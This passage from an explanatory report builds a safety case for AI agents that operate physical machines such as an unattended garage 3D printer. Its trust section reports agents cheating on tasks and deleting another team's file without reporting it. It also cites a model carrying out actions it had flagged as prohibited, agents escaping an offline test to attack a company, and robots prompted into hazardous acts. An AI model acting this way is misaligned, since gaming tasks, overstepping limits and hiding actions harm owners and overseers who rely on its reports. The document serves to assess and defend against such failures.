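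NIST's work on identity is at an earlier stage. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization and how to make logs tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse. These matter for machines too, because an outsider with a stolen token could send commands as a trusted agent.

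The proposed NIST project would demonstrate agents doing office work, security and software development, and none of its examples involves a machine. It would begin with agents inside an organization and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's agent ordering an experiment from a cloud lab. Home users would have to wait for a later phase.

One option in the draft is to build on OAuth, the standard that MCP already uses for issuing access tokens. OAuth, like Bambu Lab's authorization system, can show that an agent is allowed to start a print but not that the build plate is clear.

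### A safety case for one unattended printer

Suppose an agent starts overnight jobs on an enclosed desktop 3D printer in a garage, using PLA, a common plastic, and designs that the owner has approved. Before claiming that these runs are acceptably safe for the people in the house, the owner has to define "acceptably safe". The standard could be that fewer than one run in 100,000 causes a fire that spreads beyond the printer's cabinet.

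A safety case divides this claim into smaller ones, each with an argument and evidence:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The heaters are very unlikely to start a fire | A thermal fuse on each heater cuts the power if the firmware fails | The fuse's rating, an inspection of the wiring and a supervised bench test |
| A fire that starts anyway will not spread | The printer stands in a metal cabinet on concrete, and a smoke alarm cuts the mains power | A check of the cabinet before each run and a monthly alarm test |
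| The moving parts will not hurt anyone | The motors are weak, and nobody is in the garage | A measurement of their force and a sensor on the door |
| The agent can start only approved jobs | Separate software permits one start of one file, and only with a clear plate | Tests with commands that the software should refuse |
| A person learns of a failure in time | An outside service calls the owner if the printer stops reporting | A monthly test with the network cable unplugged |

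The table also shows what would invalidate the case. A different plastic may need higher temperatures or give off more harmful fumes. If someone stores paint beside the cabinet, or a teenager starts sleeping above the garage, the owner has to reconsider the claims about fire. A new model, new firmware or a new tool for the agent should also lead to a review.

For a lab robot, claims about the chemicals would replace the claims about fire, and the evidence would have to cover spills and dropped containers. The claim about motion would also be harder to support if people worked beside the robot.

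### Limited hazards and physical limits

The easiest safety argument to check is that the machine can't do much harm, as in GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, but it holds only while the hazard stays small. For example, if a robot has moved food colouring for a year, its safety case becomes weak once someone loads a flammable solvent.

This argument alone isn't enough for the garage printer, because its heaters can start a fire. The printer also needs physical limits that work whatever the agent does. Barez recommends safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. He and his colleagues had used text prompts alone to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the same robots refused openly malicious commands.

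An invented calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose that the agent asks for a dangerous temperature in one run in 100, the firmware's limit fails once in 100 such requests, and the thermal fuse fails once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the heater overheats this way in one run in ten million:

```
1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000
```

If the agent first edits the firmware to remove the limit, only the fuse remains, and the rate rises to one in 100,000, which uses up the owner's entire allowance for fires. Safeguards can also fail together for ordinary reasons, such as a loose temperature sensor that the firmware and an electronic cutoff share.

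The fuse also protects against faults unrelated to AI. For example, the electronic switch that controls a heater can fail in the "on" position, and then the firmware can't turn the heater off.

### How far to trust an agent's behaviour

Another argument is that the agent won't try to get around its limits. The best recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

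These differences are large enough to matter when an owner chooses a model. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, so owners have good reason to review permissions whenever the model changes. The rates are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. An agent that clears a printer's error message so that a job can continue would make a similar mistake.

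Nobody knows whether these cheating rates carry over to machines. If the lowest rate (0.8%) did, a model running ten jobs a night in a workshop would cheat on about 29 a year. Most of those would probably cause no physical harm, but the rate is far too high for the model's good behavior to be the only protection against fire. A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a model can resist attack. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's separate test of planted instructions, even though they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

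Telling agents not to cheat helps, but it isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. In a workshop, that shift would be dangerous, because an agent that probes the control system can do more damage than one that looks up an answer.

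Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and it treats the results as minimum estimates because that monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* includes an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The institute also warns that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if it doesn't become more common.

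Network isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A printer on the same network as an agent therefore needs its own limits, even if the agent was given no tool for using it.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

A workshop may have one agent prepare the design, another schedule the work and a third run the machine. Agents that behave well alone may not behave well as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model.

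In one experiment, AI agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both with these patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The experiment compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

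A more capable model doesn't reliably narrow or widen the gap. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would miss patients, and fix the problem if they noticed it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but they explained the recommender results less well.

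Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Group chats didn't reliably help either. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it.

The study used only Claude models, and no team controlled a machine, but the same failure could happen in a workshop. The design agent might leave the clamps for the machine agent to check, while the machine agent treats any approved design as safe to run. Naming a safety lead takes little effort, but the workshop should copy only part of the study's arrangement. The lead in the study could edit any file, and an agent with that much control over a machine could remove the machine's limits. It would be safer if the lead could stop any job and report to a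 named person, but could not change limits or start anything.

### What 3,000 safe runs prove

Owners will naturally point to a machine's record. Suppose the garage printer has completed 3,000 runs without an accident. If the chance of an accident in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians often ask how high p could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance:

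```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p ≈ 0.001
```

The record shows, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that.

The garage owner wanted fewer than one serious fire in 100,000 runs. Supporting that figure in the same way would take about 300,000 runs without a fire, which is more than 800 years for one printer running every night. A single accident also weakens the evidence considerably. One accident in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the accident rate to about one in 630.

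Even these limits assume that the runs are independent and that future runs will be like past ones. Printing the same file 3,000 times mostly tests that file. Runs with the owner in the next room don't count as evidence for unattended printing, because the owner may have fixed small problems without recording them. A change of model can make much of the record irrelevant to the agent's reliability, though it remains useful evidence about the heaters.

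The owner learns more from near misses than from a clean record. If the firmware blocked 40 requests for excessive temperatures in 3,000 runs, the owner knows roughly how often the agent relies on that limit. Each near miss also gives the owner a chance to fix the cause before anything burns.

Public collections of incidents can't give an accident rate, because they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, of which 17.2% involved destructive actions. The reports are unverified, but they are still useful for finding failures that a safety case has overlooked.

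### The case for more autonomy

Keeping a person involved has risks of its own. People mistype tool lengths, forget to clear the plate and skip steps at the end of a long shift. An operator who has to stand beside a mill to approve its commands can be hit by a broken cutter. A chemist who approves each step at the bench may breathe fumes if something goes wrong. Moving these people to another room prevents some injuries, even if the machines fail just as often.

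An agent can watch several sensors all night and respond within seconds, while a sleeping owner may take hours. This is the strongest reason to let agents pause jobs and turn off heaters without asking. It is a much weaker reason to let them start jobs, because waiting for the owner's approval usually only delays the work.

As with self-driving labs, there is too little accident data to tell whether more autonomy makes workshops safer overall. A fair comparison would count injuries and damage per thousand jobs, with and without a person present, for the same machine and the same kind of work. Workshops could collect this data if they logged attended and unattended runs in the same way.

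CISA and its partners warn that operators can lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed, and may miss a danger because they expect the AI to report it. Regular practice running the machines without the agent would help, and would show whether the emergency procedures still work.

An owner can extend an agent's permissions one class at a time. The owner of the garage printer could start by letting the agent only watch and pause jobs, then let it start short prints while the owner is home. Overnight printing should wait until the fuse, the smoke alarm and the outside call have all passed their tests, even if many daytime prints have gone well.
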